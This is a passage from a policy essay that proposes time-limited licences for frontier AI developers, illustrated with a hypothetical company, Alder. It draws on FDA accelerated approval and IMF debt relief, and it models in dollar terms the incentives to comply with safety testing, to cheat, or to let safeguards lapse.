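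### What drug approval suggests

Drug regulators have long let a few people take a drug before many do. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI in a similar way, describes the American process. A company studies a drug's dose and toxicity, then runs several phases of clinical trials involving thousands of patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes 6 to 10 months to decide whether the company may sell the drug, and continues to monitor it afterwards.

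Alder's interim access is closer to the FDA's accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence if it then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. According to *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, the FDA approved cancer drugs for 167 uses in this way between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61% of these uses had full approval, 19% had lost approval and 20% were still pending. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years.

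Missing a deadline often had little effect. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed their trial deadlines. RAPS's *Study* describes research on cancer drugs that lost approval for five uses after failing their confirmatory trials. The drugs had stayed approved for those uses for a median of 46 months, during which they made up 26% of the treatments that patients in the study started.

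Congress has since required companies to report on their trials about every 180 days, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. It has also allowed the FDA to use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if a company does not pursue its trial diligently.

The European Union gives medicines conditional approval for only a year at a time. The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation* reviews the first 30 cases, from 2006 to mid-2016. Companies generally delivered their evidence on time, and regulators revoked or suspended no approvals. The yearly renewals may have kept companies diligent. But most of the studies were already under way when the agency required them, so the companies might have finished them anyway.

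Alder's licence expires, as a European drug approval does, but after half the time. A developer may change its model every week, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after approval. Attackers also learn how to get round safeguards, so a test result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. And a patient accepts a drug's risks in the hope of getting better, while the victim of a cyberattack gets nothing from the model that made the attack possible.

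### Waivers, appeals and the evaluator's fee

The authority may excuse a late report or a missing document once, for up to 30 days, if Alder is already correcting the problem. This follows the IMF's rule for waivers, but the authority can never waive a test that bears directly on serious harm, as all four of Alder's do. If a test stops making sense, as Chad's targets for treating infections did, the authority must replace it for every developer. It must also publish each waiver with its reasons, so that other developers can see what it will excuse.

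In debt relief, the Boards of the IMF and the World Bank made the final decision. AI developers in 2026 had little more recourse than debtor countries did. In August, five senators wrote to the Trump administration to ask what notice a company would get before the government restricted its model, whether it could submit technical evidence, and how it could appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

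The scheme adopts rules for emergency orders from the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a fresh finding of danger. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to end it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

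In the scheme, the authority likewise has the burden of proof when it takes away access early, while Alder has it when applying for access or renewal. Restrictions stay in force during an appeal, since a wrongful delay is usually the lesser harm.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit costs about $300,000 to $600,000 and that a deeper one lasting several months costs $1 million or more. If Alder's entry tests cost $500,000 and each full round costs $1.5 million, the first year of testing, with one renewal, would cost $3.5 million, or about five days of Alder's income from interim access.

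Alder does not choose or pay its evaluator. Every licensed developer contributes to a common fund in proportion to its revenue, and the authority assigns the evaluators. If ten developers each needed $3.5 million of testing, a company with 1% of their combined revenue would pay $350,000. The debt relief scheme had a similar advantage, since the lenders' own staff did the checking and a country could not choose lenient inspectors. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill to see its next model may soften their criticism.

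A common fund does not create more evaluators, though. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI, so the authority would have few to choose from. Some of them may also hope to work for Alder.

### When compliance pays

Full access brings Alder $80 million a month more than interim access. If the evaluator catches Alder hiding a breach, the authority can return it to interim access for three months, which would cost it $240 million. Complying costs Alder $60 million over a six-month licence, mostly for staff, computing power and slower releases. The evaluator has a 50% chance of catching a hidden breach. Alder does better by complying if:

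$60 million < $240 million × 0.5 × chance of withholding

Complying and not complying are equally good for Alder when the chance of withholding is 50%. If Alder thinks the authority is less likely than that to carry out its threat, Alder will expect to do better by not complying.

Better detection can make up for a hesitant authority. If the evaluator catches 80% of breaches, compliance breaks even when the authority has only about a 31% chance of withholding access after a breach is caught. If the evaluator catches 25%, the authority would have to withhold access every time for compliance to break even.

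Now suppose that a rival is about to release a similar model.

| Situation | Cost of complying | Loss if the authority withholds access | Break-even chance of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $60 million | $240 million | 50% |
| The rival wins customers while Alder completes its safety work | $90 million | $240 million | 75% |
| The rival also takes part of the market, so full access is worth less | $90 million | $180 million | 100% |
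| In addition, customers who leave during the penalty never return | $90 million | $300 million | 60% |

A rival therefore makes complying more expensive, but it can either reduce or increase what Alder stands to lose by cheating. A rival will probably also make the authority more reluctant to act, especially if the rival is foreign. Suppose Alder thought, before the rival appeared, that it had a 70% chance of losing access if it cheated, and now thinks the chance is 40%. It would have complied before, but now does better by cheating in all three situations with a rival.

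A fine would help because it costs Alder money without sending its users to the rival. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation of its verification rules, so one violation could cost about $180 million over a six-month licence. If the authority had a 50% chance of detecting the violation and always imposed the fine, the expected cost would be $90 million, the same as Alder's cost of complying when a rival is about to launch.

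The expiry date also makes it easier for the authority to enforce its conditions. A lender has to decide to stop paying, whereas Alder's licence ends unless an official signs a statement that Alder passed the tests.

### Alder complies

Alder completes its prior actions and begins interim access on 1 February. At first its safeguards block only 97% of known jailbreaks. It retrains its classifier, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and passes the last of the four tests at the end of April. It gets full access on 1 May. Unlike Anthropic, Alder could read the list of tests before it finished training the model.

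Alder earned $60 million in its three months of interim access. Each further month would have cost it $80 million in lost income, so the flexible date gave it a strong reason to hurry. In August it prepares a substantially changed model. The evaluator repeats the tests that the changes could affect, while customers keep using the old version. Alder passes the full set of tests again in October, and the authority renews its licence on 1 November.

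Alder might have done all this without the scheme, just as some governments would have reformed without debt relief. In that case, the scheme's main benefit is to help customers tell Alder from a careless competitor. Customers should still not assume that the model is safe, because an attacker with three months might find capabilities that a three-week audit missed. In Brundage and colleagues' example of such an audit, the evaluators "found no evidence" that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

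### Alder misses a test as a rival launches

In this version, Alder has passed three tests by mid-June, and a rival plans to release a similar model on 1 July. On 20 June, hired hackers copy the dummy file without Alder noticing. Alder needs six weeks to repair the weakness and asks for a waiver. It points out that the delay will cost it $120 million in income, and that customers who choose the rival may never come back.

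The authority has to refuse, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Alder keeps its interim users while it makes the repair, and its interim access, which was due to end on 31 July, continues for up to two more months. It repeats only the failed test and passes in early August. As in debt relief, the penalty for failing is a delay. Alder does not face the three-month penalty for hiding a failure, because it hid nothing. If the authority punished open failures as heavily as hidden ones, the next developer would have more reason to hide its own.

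The authority would come under heavy pressure to give way. The senators who wrote in August 2026 warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese lab had roughly doubled after the government suspended Anthropic's models. A share price reflects what investors expect and is weak evidence that customers switched, but officials would find the argument hard to ignore.

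If the rival is American, it must pass the same tests, so the authority has a good case for making Alder wait. The case is weaker if a Chinese company is about to publish the weights of an equally capable model. Thieves would then have less reason to steal Alder's weights, and delaying Alder would protect the public less. But the rival's claims are poor evidence that its model is as capable. The authority should test that model once the weights are published and, if it is as capable as claimed, relax the condition for every developer. An exemption for Alder alone would encourage other developers to time their requests for just before a rival's launch.

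The scheme cannot stop Congress from exempting Alder, or a president from privately pressuring the authority. Published rules would at least make an exemption easier to notice.

### Alder lapses after gaining full access

Here Alder gets full access on 1 May and soon has 10 million users. In July a new manager decides to save $10 million a month, mainly by cutting the team that watches for misuse. When the evaluator attacks from ten secret accounts in August, Alder closes only three of them.

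Unlike creditors after the completion point, the authority can still act. It gives Alder two weeks to restore the team. If Alder does nothing, it has to return to 1 million users for three months. Even if the evaluator had missed the cuts, Alder would have had to pass the tests again before its licence expired on 31 October.

Cutting off nine million users would be hard to defend if some of them were hospitals. A restriction can also spread to users it was not aimed at. In June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check which users were foreigners. Trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, four days before the government lifted the remaining restrictions. Alder therefore has to keep an up-to-date list of essential users, who would be the last to lose access.

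The authority's threat is still likely to be weakest when Alder has the most users. If Alder puts the chance of withholding at 40%, its expected loss from cheating is $240 million × 0.5 × 0.4, or $48 million. That is less than the $60 million it saves over six months, so Alder gains by making the cuts. The authority may not be able to change its reputation quickly, but it can check more often. If this raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%, the expected loss rises to about $77 million, which is more than Alder saves.

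Alder could also fight the penalty. Pink Sheet's *Fighting Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Hinders Other Sponsors' Applications, FDA’s Pazdur Says* reports that the FDA's Richard Pazdur asked drug companies to consider the "greater good" before contesting a withdrawal, because such disputes delay other companies' applications. Keeping the restriction in force during an appeal removes Alder's reward for dragging out the case, but the authority's staff would still have to spend time on it.

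The scheme is weakest against a lapse that users never see. Alder could secretly train a more capable model and use it inside the company while its public model kept passing every test. Brundage and colleagues say that a moderately deep audit lasting several months cannot detect undisclosed training runs. They say a more intrusive kind of audit could detect most of them, but in January 2026 they judged that it was not yet feasible.
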